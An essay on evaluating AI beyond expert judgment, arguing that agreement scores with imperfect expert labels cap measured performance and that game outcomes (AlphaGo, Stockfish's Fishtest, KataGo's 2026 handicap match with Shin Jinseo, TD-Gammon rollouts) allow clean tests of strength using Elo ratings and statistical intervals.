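# Game outcomes as the clean case of judging AI beyond expert judgment

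## Why agreement with experts cannot prove superiority

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that professional commentators at first took for a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026) credits that move with deciding it.

Someone grading AlphaGo by whether it chose the moves a professional would choose would have marked that move wrong, but would have had no complaint if they had graded it by who won. Outside games, developers mostly have to grade by expert opinion. They collect a set of questions, such as whether an X-ray shows fluid around the lung, then ask specialists for the answers and count how often the system's answers match.

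A reference label is the answer that counts as correct when scoring a system, and it is often an expert's opinion. An agreement score is the share of cases in which the system gives the same answer as the experts. An outcome is what happens after a decision, such as a game won or a patient's death, not anyone's opinion of the decision.

### The ceiling

Suppose experts answer 100 yes-or-no questions, 80 of them correctly, and their answers become the reference labels. A machine that answers all 100 correctly matches the experts on the 80 they got right and differs from them on the 20 they got wrong, so its agreement score is 80%. A machine that copies the experts' answers, including their errors, scores 100%. The table adds some less extreme cases.

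| Machine | Correct answers out of 100 | Agreement score |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no errors | 100 | 80% |
| Copies every expert answer | 80 | 100% |
| Errs on 10 questions that the experts also miss | 90 | 90% |
| Errs on 10 questions that the experts get right | 90 | 70% |
| Repeats the experts' 20 errors and adds 20 of its own | 60 | 80% |

The perfect machine and the worst machine in the table have the same agreement score. Besides accuracy, the score depends on whether the machine errs on the same questions as the experts. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, call the middle column "oracle accuracy" and complain that it has been confused with agreement in many benchmarks.

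Medical statisticians have long called this problem imperfect gold standard bias. It can make a new test look better or worse than it is, depending on whether the test and the reference tend to err on the same patients, as *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains. The bias is not always large. In the simulations of *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, the estimated difference between two tests was badly off only when one test shared the reference's errors and the other did not. Unfortunately, a claim of superiority depends on that kind of comparison, between a machine that copies the experts' errors and a perfect one. Statisticians can correct for a flawed reference, but the methods in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* require them to know its error rates already and assume that its errors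 are independent of the new test's.

Bad labels can hide much of a model's ability. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists re-examined six physics benchmarks. On one, a set of 50 expert-written problems in condensed matter theory, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored 61.0% against the supplied answers. After the physicists repaired 29 of the problems and dropped one, it scored 87.2%. Its score on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam also rose, from 47.3% to 78.7%, but this is weaker evidence because the physicists discarded 86 of the 202 questions and audited only questions that the model appeared to fail. Such repairs are possible in physics because an auditor can derive the answer again, whereas a radiologist who rereads a disputed X-ray mostly adds another opinion.

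### Asking more experts

The obvious remedy is to compare the machine with the majority answer of a panel instead of one expert's answer. If five experts each get 80% of the questions right and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 94% of the time, so a perfect machine would agree with it about 94% of the time.

That result depends on the experts making their errors independently. Suppose instead that 10 of the 100 questions mislead every expert, perhaps because they all learned from the same textbook, and that each expert's remaining errors fall at random over the other 90. Each expert is still right 80% of the time, but the majority of five is now right only 89% of the time, and even a panel of a thousand could not exceed 90%. The perfect machine is marked wrong on all ten misleading questions, and adding experts only makes the wrong labels look more certain.

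The labels mean even less when experts disagree. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) models another expert as a biased coin. If 60% of specialists favour the majority label on some kind of case, the next specialist has a 60% chance of matching it. On 100 such cases, that specialist has about a 1.6 in 100,000 chance of matching 80 or more labels. The chance is 99% when 90% of specialists agree. When specialists are evenly split, the next one scores no better than someone tossing a coin. On this account, an adjudicator who breaks ties does not help much, because the adjudicator's label is one more expert's opinion and another adjudicator might choose differently.

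They tested the model on CheXpert, a Stanford collection of chest X-rays in which five radiologists had labelled each of 500 test images and three other radiologists had taken the same test. The three matched the label about 95% of the time when the five agreed, but only 63% of the time when the five split three to two, close to the 60% expected from the coin. This drop can make AI appear to outperform experts. In spotting support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, the three radiologists scored 0.98 on the unanimous images, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and false findings, and beat two leading AI models by more than 0.22. On the split images, where the labels were least trustworthy, the radiologists fell to 0.72 while the AI models stayed at about 0.76 and so came out ahead.

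A system can also agree with experts more than the experts agree with each other, but this does not prove superiority. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, argued from simulations that experts' agreement with each other sets no upper limit on a machine's score. The running example shows why. Two independent experts who are each right 80% of the time agree on 68 questions in 100: 64 they both get right and 4 they both get wrong. A perfect machine agrees with either of them on 80. But a machine that had only learned to reproduce the majority vote of five such experts would agree with a sixth on about 77, so a high figure does not distinguish a perfect machine from a good imitation of the panel.

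In *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026), two AI judges graded answers on medical topics such as sepsis and cardiology. Their average agreement with an expert, corrected for chance, was 0.59 and 0.55, compared with 0.48 between two experts. The paper describes this as "alignment with a noisy panel, not superiority to it". *TenetBench* (2026), a Russian test of language models against professional codes of ethics, states that its AI judge's high agreement with an adjudicated panel establishes that judge and panel assign the same label, "not that either is right".

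### When agreement could be enough

Xu and colleagues prove that, under two assumptions, agreement can still show that a machine is better than the average human annotator, even if nobody knows the true answers.

Their proof puts a cap on the humans and a floor under the machine. The cap assumes that annotators are at least as likely to be right on a question when a colleague is right. In that case

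average human accuracy ≤ √(average agreement between annotators),

where the average runs over all pairs and includes each annotator's perfect agreement with themselves. The floor is simply the machine's agreement score with the panel's label. It holds provided that, on questions the panel gets wrong, the machine is more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one. If the floor lies above the cap, the machine is better than the average annotator. (With a finite set of questions there is a margin for luck, which they also calculate.)

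In the earlier example of five independent experts, the cap is 86% and the perfect machine's floor is 94%, so the method correctly certifies the perfect machine. A machine that copies the panel's majority vote would have a floor of 100%, although it is right only 94% of the time. The proviso fails for this machine because it is never right on the questions the panel gets wrong.

The proof therefore depends on whether a machine shares the panel's errors, which can't be checked without the true answers. Xu and colleagues had true answers for the toy tasks on which they tested their assumptions, but not for the language benchmarks on which they concluded that several models were probably superhuman. Systems that learn from human labels may well pick up human errors too. The bar for counting as superhuman is also fairly low, since the panel's own majority vote clears it, with 94 answers right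 against the average expert's 80.

In *Position*, Kaul and Khurshid (2026) write that treating opinion as truth in medicine makes it hard to achieve "(or even recognize)" performance beyond any human expert. However, their proposal to rely more on what happens to patients is open to dispute.

### What chess and Go have instead

Chess and Go are two-player games without chance, in which the players take turns and both see the whole board. In chess, a player wins by checkmate, an attack on the king that no legal move can answer, and some games end in a draw. In Go, the players place black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, capturing stones and surrounding territory, until both pass. The higher score wins. White receives extra points for moving second, 7.5 in DeepMind's matches, and the half point prevents a tie.

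A program can match experts' moves less often than another program and still play better. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) compares two neural networks trained at DeepMind. One learned to predict human moves. The other, AlphaGo Zero's, learned purely by self-play, in which a program plays against itself and learns from the results. On positions from professional games, the human-trained network picked the professional's move 54.3% of the time and AlphaGo Zero's network 49.0%. Yet AlphaGo Zero was much the stronger player. It overtook the human-trained player within a day of starting to learn, and after three days it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

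Agreement with human players can still rise with strength, though. A larger and stronger AlphaGo Zero matched professionals' moves slightly more often, at 51.3%. In chess, *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) reports that strong versions of the program Stockfish predict human moves better than weak versions do, even when the humans are weak players. Strong players of any kind often find the same move. But the best predictor in the paper's tests was Maia, a network trained on human games to play like people of a given standard rather than to win.

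AlphaGo Zero's game results showed which program was better without any expert having to approve its moves. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) point out in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* that people can easily tell whether a chess program won, even when they cannot tell whether a particular move was correct. Five properties of these games make the result a clean test, and medicine differs on each.

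- The rules fix the result. Checkmate is checkmate, whatever a grandmaster thinks of the play that led to it. Ordinary human scoring in Go can be unclear if a game stops before the players have settled their borders, so Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero with a scoring rule that covers those positions too. In medicine people must first decide what counts as winning, for instance when a longer life comes with more pain.

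- Results come quickly and cheaply. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days, at roughly 0.4 seconds a move. A treatment may need years to show its effect.

- Players can start again from the same position. Every game begins from the same board, and a tester can also set up a position from the middle of a game and try a different move. No doctor can return a patient to the morning before the operation.

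- Testers can hold everything except the player equal. They can give both sides the same clock and let each play both colours. For the 100-game match, Silver and colleagues used the time limits of the match against Lee Sedol; the computing hardware did differ, but AlphaGo Zero had the smaller share, with 4 specialised chips against 48. Patients differ from one another in ways that nobody has recorded, and so does the rest of their care.

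- A bad move harms nobody. AlphaGo Zero began by playing at random, and each of its millions of practice games had a loser, at no cost to anyone. A bad medical decision can injure or kill the patient.

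## Measuring strength by win rates and Elo ratings

Nobody disputes who won a game of chess or Go, so anyone with a list of results can estimate how strong the players are. The simplest estimate is the win rate, the share of points a player scores over a set of games, with a draw counting as half a win. But a 75% win rate against beginners is less impressive than a 50% win rate against grandmasters, so a win rate is of little use unless you know how strong the opponents were. The physicist Arpad Elo devised a rating system that takes the opponents' strength into account, and the international chess federation adopted it in 1970.

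### From win rates to ratings

Each player has an Elo rating, and the difference between two ratings predicts the score when the two players meet. If a player is rated d points above an opponent, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

| Rating lead | Expected score per game |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 50.3% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 191 | 75% |
| 400 | 91% |
| 800 | 99% |

Turning the formula round gives the rating lead that corresponds to a score s:

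d = 400 × log₁₀(s / (1 − s)).

For a 75% score, s / (1 − s) is 3. The base-10 logarithm of 3 is about 0.477, and multiplying that by 400 gives a rating difference of about 191 points.

Elo predictions depend only on the differences between players' ratings. Adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would leave every prediction the same, so a rating of 2,800 is meaningful only in relation to the other ratings on the scale.

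The formula can also predict results between players who have never met. If Ann scores 75% against Ben, and Ben scores 75% against Cara, then Ann is 382 points above Cara and should score 90% against her. This prediction assumes that rating gaps add up, and it fails if Ann usually beats Ben, Ben usually beats Cara and Cara usually beats Ann.

After each game the ratings change by a simple rule:

new rating = old rating + K × (actual score − expected score),

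where K is a constant that sets how fast ratings move. Suppose K is 20 and a player rated 1,600 meets one rated 1,791. The weaker player's expected score is 0.25, so a win brings 15 points, a draw 5, and a loss costs 5. A player who wins one such game in four and loses the rest gains 15 points and loses 15, ending up where they started. If the player does better than that, the rating climbs until the predictions catch up.

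Neither the win rate nor the Elo formula takes the moves into account, so a supposed mistake or a brilliant move matters only if it changes the result. An Elo rating is also a forecast of future scores, so anyone who doubts it can test it by arranging more games.

### How much a record proves

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1, an 80% score, which the Elo formula converts into a lead of 241 points. But five games is a small sample. If the two had been equally strong, AlphaGo would still have had a 19% chance of winning at least four.

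A 95% interval gives the range of long-run win rates that fit a record reasonably well. It excludes any win rate that would give less than a 2.5% chance of a record at least as good, or less than a 2.5% chance of one at least as bad. For AlphaGo's 4–1 win over Lee, the interval runs from 28% to 99.5%. AlphaGo could therefore have been anywhere from 161 Elo points weaker than Lee to 918 points stronger, so the match on its own doesn't rule out that the two were equally strong.

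| Record | 95% interval for the win rate | The same in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| 4–1 | 28% to 99.5% | −161 to +918 |
| 12–3 | 52% to 96% | +13 to +538 |
| 89–11 | 81% to 94% | +254 to +490 |
| 100–0 | 96.4% to 100% | +570 or more |

The 12–3 record is imaginary. It has the same 80% score as 4–1, but fifteen games are just enough to exclude an even match.

After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee. A player with a true win rate p wins 100 games in a row with probability p^100, which is 2.5% when p is 96.4%. AlphaGo Zero was therefore at least 570 Elo points stronger. The record sets no upper limit on the lead, because a perfect score fits a lead of 1,000 points about as well as a lead of 5,000.

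The two matches can be combined to estimate AlphaGo Zero's strength relative to Lee. At the pessimistic end of both intervals, the older version was 161 points weaker than Lee, and AlphaGo Zero was only 570 points stronger than the older version. AlphaGo Zero would still be 409 points above Lee, with an expected score of 91% against him. It never played him, so this conclusion assumes that rating differences can be added across the two matches. Still, it is much better evidence that Go programs had become superhuman than Lee's match alone.

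These intervals are calculated as if each game were an independent trial with the same odds. But people get tired and learn about their opponents from one game to the next, so their odds can change. If two programs always gave the same reply to the same position, a hundred games from the opening position would just repeat the same one or two games. Testers of chess programs deal with this by starting games from many different positions.

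### The AlphaGo ladder

Silver and colleagues published ratings for four versions of AlphaGo. The last column of the table applies the Elo formula to the rating gap between each version and the one before.

| Version | Best-known opponent | Elo rating | Expected score against the version before |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Fan Hui, the European champion | 3,144 | – |
| AlphaGo Lee | Lee Sedol | 3,739 | 96.8% |
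| AlphaGo Master | Ke Jie, then the world number one | 4,858 | 99.8% |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days of training | AlphaGo Master | 5,185 | 86.8% |

For comparison, a chart in *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) puts Crazy Stone, an earlier Go program, at about 1,900.

The ratings came mostly from a tournament in which the programs played each other at five seconds a move. A statistical program then searched for the ratings that best fit all the results. Such a tournament determines only the differences between the programs' ratings. To put the programs on the same scale as human players, Silver and colleagues added the results of the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol, and kept AlphaGo Fan at the rating it had received in earlier work. They explained that without the human games, a bias from self-play would have made AlphaGo's ratings unrealistically high. A new version may be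 especially good at beating its predecessor, whose play it was trained on, without improving as much against other opponents.

The ladder's connection to human ratings is therefore imprecise, because it depends on two short matches, and the interval for one of them, the 4–1 result, is more than 1,000 points wide. Some of the gaps between programs are also imprecise. AlphaGo Master's lead of 1,119 points over AlphaGo Lee means that it should lose about one game in 630, so only a very long tournament would include enough losses to estimate the gap well.

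The top step of the ladder is easier to check. In a separate match with two hours of thinking time per player, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. The ladder's 327-point gap between them predicts about 87 wins in 100, and it lies well inside the interval of 254 to 490 points estimated from the match alone.

### Measuring a gain of two points

AlphaGo's versions were hundreds of Elo points apart. The volunteers who develop Stockfish, a free chess program, mostly work on changes worth a few points or less. They test each change on Fishtest, a system that spreads the games over many volunteers' computers. Stockfish's *Statistical Methods and Algorithms in Fishtest* describes the statistics used in these tests.

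In a test, a copy of Stockfish with the change plays a copy without it. Fishtest takes a starting position from a collection called an opening book, and the two copies play it twice, swapping colours after the first game. If the position favours White, each copy gets the benefit once.

Fishtest then records the result of the pair. The changed copy can get five results: two losses (0 points), a loss and a draw (½), two draws or a win and a loss (1), a win and a draw (1½), or two wins (2). Counting pairs makes the test more sensitive than counting single games. Suppose a position is so good for White that White always wins. Two equal programs would split every pair 1–1, so the pair scores would never vary. Someone who counted the games singly would attribute the mix of wins and losses to luck and ask for many more games to average it out. Stockfish's documentation reports a substantial saving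 from counting pairs. It also uses the difference between the pair and single-game calculations to estimate how lopsided the book's openings are.

As the games come in, Fishtest runs a sequential probability ratio test to compare two hypotheses, for example that the change gains nothing and that it gains two points. It calculates how probable the results so far would be under each hypothesis and takes the logarithm of the ratio. If the developers accept a 5% risk of approving a useless change and a 5% risk of rejecting a good one, the test stops when the logarithm reaches 2.94 or −2.94, which means the results are about 19 times as probable under one hypothesis as under the other. Fishtest uses a generalised form of the test because the frequencies of the five pair results aren't known in advance and have to be estimated from the games.

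A sequential test suits this work because most bad changes can be detected early. Stopping an ordinary test as soon as the result looks good would be misleading, since any run of games looks good at some point if it goes on long enough. A sequential test's limits already account for repeated checks.

Fishtest also checks its volunteers' machines. A statistical test flags any computer whose results differ too much from the others', because a faulty machine could spoil the measurement of a very small gain.

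#### Why it takes tens of thousands of games

A gain of two Elo points raises the expected score from 50% to 50.29%. Detecting that gain requires enough games to bring the random error in the measured score below 0.29 percentage points.

Luck affects results less when the programs draw more often. If two equal players draw a share D of their games, the standard deviation of a single result is ½ × √(1 − D). That is 0.5 with no draws and 0.285 with draws in 67.6% of games, the rate in a Fishtest run discussed below. At that rate, the average over n games has a standard deviation of 0.285/√n.

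After 9,800 games, this is 0.29 percentage points, as large as the gain itself. After about 38,000 games it is half as large, and a score of 50.29% would just exclude zero at the usual 95% level. Even that is a poor test, because a change truly worth two points would fall short of the mark about half the time. To keep both kinds of error down to 5%, a test of fixed length needs about 106,000 games. A sequential test with the same error rates needs about 52,000 on average if the change really is worth two points. (These figures count games singly, so pairing would lower them somewhat.)

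The number of games needed to detect a gain in strength grows with the inverse square of the gain, so detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many games. The same arithmetic applies to the number of patients needed in a clinical trial.

In *SPRT questions*, Blass brought an example to a forum of chess programmers. An older Fishtest run was still going after 233,707 games, with 38,339 wins, 37,483 losses and the rest drawn. That score implies a gain of 1.3 Elo points, give or take 0.8. The test's two hypotheses, converted to ordinary Elo, were a gain of zero and a gain of about 2.4. The true gain seemed to lie almost exactly halfway between them, which is where a sequential test takes longest. Blass asked whether it would be simpler to accept the change and stop. The question was reasonable, since the results already made it very likely that the change helped a little, but the test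 was built to choose between two particular sizes of gain, and neither fitted the results well.

In a reply, another member simulated 10,000 tests between equal programs, with the hypotheses set about two points above and below zero. The tests took 28,899 games on average, and the longest took 241,322.

#### Normalised Elo

The calculation above shows a drawback of ordinary Elo for planning tests. Two points take about 52,000 games when 67.6% of games are drawn, but about 160,000 when none are. What decides the length of a test is the size of the gain compared with the luck in a single game. Fishtest therefore states its hypotheses in normalised Elo, which divides one by the other:

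normalised Elo ≈ 347 × (score − ½) / (standard deviation of one game).

The constant 347 makes ordinary and normalised Elo agree for evenly matched players who never draw. When 67.6% of games are drawn, two ordinary points correspond to 3.5 normalised points. A developer who sets a test's limits in normalised Elo knows roughly how long the test will run, whatever the draw rate or opening book.

Fifty gains of two Elo points each add up to 100 points, or a 64% score against the old program. A grandmaster probably couldn't notice any one of those gains by looking at the moves.

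#### Where chess programs stand now

Stockfish had a rating a little above 3,600 in 2025 on the Computer Chess Rating Lists, which volunteers compile from games between programs. The highest official rating any human had reached by then was Magnus Carlsen's 2,882, in 2014. That gap predicts that Stockfish would score more than 98% of the points against Carlsen at his best. The prediction is unreliable, though, because the two ratings come from separate groups of players who rarely play each other. The gap could be quite wrong without anyone noticing, since few people want to play a long match in which they expect to lose almost every game.

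### When one side always loses

A perfect record gives only a lower limit on the gap in strength between two players. To measure the gap itself, testers must give the weaker player a head start large enough for it to win some games. They can adjust the head start until each side wins half the time, then use its size as the measure of the gap.

Go has a traditional handicap for games between players of unequal strength. The weaker player takes Black and puts two or more stones on the board before White's first move, and White gives up most or all of the usual extra points for moving second. In July 2026, Shin Jinseo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, played three such games in Seoul against KataGo, a free program created by David Wu. Shin had two stones, and KataGo received half a point.

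KataGo won the first game on 17 July, when Shin resigned after 245 moves (이, 2026, *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*). Shin won the second on 19 July by 4.5 points, in 290 moves and about 4 hours 50 minutes. *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026) called it the first win by a professional over KataGo in an official game. Shin won the third on 21 July by 11.5 points in 221 moves, taking the match 2–1. *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (서울신문, 2026) credited a plan of avoiding fights and quietly securing territory.

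PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* (2026) went further and called Shin the first human to defeat KataGo. That claim is too broad, because the Go forum thread *Have the new AI-inspired patterns influenced the way handicap games are played?* mentions an earlier informal win by the professional Choi Cheolhan with two stones. The thread also mentions another player who lost every game of a series to KataGo, mostly with three stones.

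#### How large the head start was

Lantz interviewed the Go teacher Nate Morse about the match. Morse valued the two stones, with half a point for White, at about 18 points on the board. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) put them at about 17.

Shin had a time advantage as well as the handicap stones. 羊城晚报 reported that he had five hours for each game and then 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and had to stop calculating during Shin's turns. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), a course on the games, says the stones and extra time were meant to give both sides roughly equal chances. KataGo has a handicap mode for games in which it starts behind. Its developers trained this mode by matching copies that could search many moves ahead against copies that could search fewer. The stronger copy learned to set problems that a weaker opponent would probably get wrong.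 Morse thought the organisers had turned such features down for this match, making KataGo less aggressive than it should be when giving stones.

The time limits probably mattered a lot. Lee Sedol told Korea JoongAng Daily (*Can't stop AI in Go*) that since retiring he had lost to AI even with a two-stone handicap in his favor. He later just managed to win when the AI had 20 seconds and he had unlimited time.

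Shin also knew his opponent well. In the second game he chose a long, complicated joseki (a corner opening pattern), and according to Morse, he had memorised the answers to it from KataGo itself. The pattern filled a large part of the board, which left KataGo less room to catch up. In the first game, an odd third move from KataGo had led Shin to think the program was playing to exploit him, and he became too cautious, then too aggressive. People learn between games, which is one reason to be careful about treating the three results as repeats of the same trial.

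#### What three games can show

Shin won two of three games, which gives a 95% interval from 9% to 99% for his win rate under these conditions. The match is therefore compatible with Shin being either a heavy favourite or a heavy underdog.

Morse said that FineArt, another strong Go program, wins about 90% of its casual online games against professionals who take two stones. If Shin's chance in each game had been only 10%, his chance of winning at least two of the three would have been 2.8%. So he probably did better than the usual professional does against FineArt. But those professionals have about a minute a move and no prize at stake, and the programs differ. We can't tell from the results how much was due to Shin's skill, his five hours, or KataGo's settings.

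When one player starts far ahead, the final margin is weak evidence of how close an even game would be, because that player can give points away and still win. Shin began the third game about 18 points ahead and won by 11.5, so he gave back only about 7 points, roughly what White normally receives for moving second. Morse made this calculation, which would suggest that Shin could have kept an even game close, but said he didn't believe it. Shin gave up points on purpose, accepting slightly worse positions because they were simpler. In an even game he would have had no points to spare and would have had to fight, and he had lost the first game after starting a fight in the centre.

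So the match is consistent with the evidence that Go programs are stronger than any human. It gives a first estimate of how much stronger one program is under particular conditions. Two stones and a large time advantage may roughly make up the difference for the best human player.

The sponsors plan to repeat the match every year and make KataGo stronger over time. Morse expected that next time KataGo might calculate during Shin's turns and use its handicap mode, while still giving him two stones. Raising the difficulty after each human win is a sensible way to find the conditions that give both sides an equal chance, but it is slow at three games a year. Estimating a win rate near 50% to within ten percentage points takes about 96 games under fixed conditions, or 32 years of matches.

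## From the result of a game to the worth of a move

Ratings show which player is stronger, but not which of that player's moves were good. A professional game of Go can last more than 200 moves, and the winner may have played several bad ones. Computer scientists use the term credit assignment for dividing the credit or blame for a result among the decisions that led to it.

A move's worth depends on the position it leads to. Suppose players who continued from the position after move A would win 60% of the time, and those who continued from the position after move B would win 52%. Playing B instead of A lowers the chance of winning by eight percentage points, even if the player who chose it goes on to win.

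These percentages depend on who plays the rest of the game. Between perfect players, any position in chess or Go has one fixed result, so a move either keeps that result or worsens it for the player who makes it. When ordinary players continue from the same position, each side has some chance of winning, which varies with their skill.

In a game, testers can estimate the chance of winning after a move by setting up the position and playing it out again. Counting wins in old games where someone played the move would be easier, but it has two problems that replaying avoids. Few positions occur twice after the opening, and a move that strong players favour will have a good record partly because strong players chose it.

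### Rollouts in backgammon

In a rollout, a computer plays a position to the end many times and averages the results. To compare two moves, it rolls out the position that each move leads to. Rollouts first changed expert opinion on a large scale in backgammon, where the dice make the same position play out differently each time.

Backgammon players race their checkers in opposite directions along a track of 24 numbered points. If a checker stands alone on a point, the opponent can land on it and send it back to the start. Two or more checkers on a point are safe and block the opponent. A win normally scores one point, or two if the loser has not yet taken any checkers off the board. Players can double the stakes during the game. The equity of a position is the average number of points a player would win from it.

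#### How TD-Gammon learned from results

*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a neural network that learned backgammon by playing against itself. Given a position, the network estimated the chances of four outcomes, a single or a double win for either side. To choose a move, it scored the position after every legal move and played the move with the best expected result.

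The network began with random weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, so at first it played at random. These games could last thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in normal human play, but they eventually ended, and each gave the network a true result to learn from.

TD-Gammon didn't wait for the end of the game to learn. After every move, it compared its latest estimate with the one before and adjusted its weights to bring the earlier estimate closer to the later one. The rule was

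w(t+1) − w(t) = α × [Y(t+1) − Y(t)] × Σ λ^(t−k) ∇Y(k),

where the sum runs over all positions k from the start of the game to the present one, t. Here w stands for the weights, Y(t) is the estimate at step t, and α is a small number that keeps each adjustment modest. ∇Y(k) is the direction in which to change the weights to raise the estimate for position k. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how far back the correction reaches.

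Suppose the estimated chance of winning falls from 60% to 45% in one step, and λ is 0.7. The rule lowers the estimate for the 60% position, and also for the position before it, with a weight of 0.7, and the one before that, with a weight of 0.49. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the next estimate. Estimates therefore become accurate first for positions near the end, then for the positions that lead to those, and so on back to the opening. A sudden fall may come from an unlucky roll rather than a bad move, but luck averages out over many games.

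Within a few thousand games, the network had learned to hit lone checkers and avoid leaving its own exposed. It learned more sophisticated ideas after tens of thousands. After 200,000 games, a version given only the raw board played about as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program. Neurogammon had learned from an expert's moves and used hand-made descriptions of important board features. When Tesauro gave the self-taught network the same descriptions, it became much stronger than Neurogammon. This was an early sign that learning from results could beat learning from expert moves, although the self-taught network had far more games to learn from.

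TD-Gammon's matches against leading players were too short to establish how good it was. Version 2.1 lost a 40-game session to former world champion Bill Robertie by one point, after leading until the last game. Even if each game had been worth only one point, luck would typically have moved the total by about six. Kit Woolsey, one of the world's best players, used rollouts to check the difficult decisions in dozens of the program's games. He concluded that "its positional judgment is far better than mine", though he claimed an advantage in some technical positions.

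#### Splitting instead of slotting

Players had a standard way to play the opening rolls 2-1, 4-1 and 5-1. They used the larger number to bring a checker down from the middle of the board and the 1 to move a checker from their 6-point to their 5-point. This second move is called slotting. If the opponent misses the lone checker, the player can cover it next turn and own a valuable blocking point. But the opponent hits it with 15 of the 36 possible rolls, and the player then loses 20 points of progress in the race.

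The alternative, called splitting, was to use the 1 to separate the two checkers furthest from home. *Playing the Slot-or-Split Rolls* (Robertie, 2006) describes splitting as the safer play.

According to Tesauro, nearly all experts had chosen slotting for thirty years. In 1992, Robertie published a rollout analysis by TD-Gammon in which splitting did better. A few top players tried splitting and did well in tournaments, and by 1995 slotting had almost vanished from tournament play. The change surprised ordinary players. When one asked about it on an internet forum, Woolsey confirmed in *Opening Rolls* (1995) that rollouts from three programs had given experts new insights into the openings.

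In later rollouts, splitting was still better for 4-1 and 5-1, but slotting was slightly ahead again for 2-1. So the experts had been wrong about 4-1 and 5-1, but correcting them on 2-1 was probably a mistake.

Judging close decisions takes many games. If every game were worth one point, the average over 1,296 games would have a typical error of 0.028 points, and the average over 46,656 games would have an error of 0.005. *Rollouts of Opening Moves* used the larger number, which is 36 × 36 × 36, so that every combination of the first three rolls appeared equally often. GNU Backgammon, a free program, took more than seven months to play out all the opening moves on that page.

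Rollouts also overturned expert judgements in more complicated positions. In the final of the 1988 World Cup, Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world, rolled 4-4 and made a play that three world-class commentators approved. TD-Gammon's choice used two of the fours in the same way, but would have used the other two to advance a pair of checkers from deep in the opponent's territory. Experts disliked this because it gave up a defensive point they considered better than the one it made. In a long rollout, TD-Gammon's play scored nearly a tenth of a point more per game than Sylvester's, and many experts revised their view of the two defensive points.

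#### Can an imperfect player judge a move?

TD-Gammon both recommended the play and carried out the rollout that supported it. The rules decided who won each game, but TD-Gammon chose the moves for both sides. If it played badly in the positions that follow slotting, slotting would look worse than it was.

Tesauro acknowledged this concern but thought it mattered little in practice. Players had already found that Expert Backgammon, a program of only intermediate strength, gave believable rollouts for most ordinary positions, although it was less reliable for deciding when to double the stakes. One reason is that both sides make similar mistakes, which partly cancel out.

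TD-Gammon's own estimates benefited from a similar cancellation. They were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, and choosing between good moves could require much finer distinctions. But the positions after two candidate moves usually looked alike, so the network made nearly the same error on both. If their true equities were 0.20 and 0.15 and the network overestimated each by 0.12, it would still rank them correctly.

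The errors don't cancel when one side has the harder task. In a "back game", a player falls far behind in the race and waits for a late chance to hit. A program that plays back games badly will lose too many of them in its rollouts, so it will undervalue every move that leads to one. A rollout measures a move's worth to the player doing the rollout, which may differ from its worth to a perfect player.

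### AlphaGo's learned judgement

In Go, playing positions out at random had produced only weak amateur play. Searching every continuation was impossible because, with about 250 legal moves a turn and games of about 150 moves, there are roughly 10^360 possible sequences. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) describe how AlphaGo learned to estimate who would win. They trained its networks in three stages.

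#### Imitating people

AlphaGo's developers first trained a policy network, which gives a probability to each possible move, on 30 million positions from an online Go server. The network learned to predict the human player's move and was right in 57.0% of new positions, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier program. Small improvements in this accuracy made AlphaGo much stronger, so copying good players was a useful way to begin.

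They also trained a much simpler network for rollouts. It matched the human move only 24.2% of the time, but chose a move in 2 millionths of a second instead of 3 thousandths.

#### Learning from wins and losses

In the second stage, a copy of the policy network played against earlier versions of itself. After each game, training made each of the winner's moves a little more likely and each of the loser's moves a little less likely.

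Rewarding every move according to the result of its game is a very crude form of credit assignment, since a blunder in a won game gets the same reward as a brilliant move. It works because good moves turn up in won games more often. Suppose a move raises a player's chance of winning from 50% to 52%. Over 100 games, it should receive about 52 rewards and 48 penalties, a difference of 4, but luck typically shifts that difference by about 10. Over 10,000 games, the expected difference is 400, and luck typically shifts it by only about 100.

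The new network won more than 80% of its games against the one that only imitated people. Without looking ahead, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest free Go program of the time. An earlier network that had only learned to predict human moves had won 11% against Pachi.

#### Predicting the winner

The third stage produced a value network, which estimates who will win from a given position. When trained on complete human games, with every position labelled by the final result, the network memorised the games. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones.

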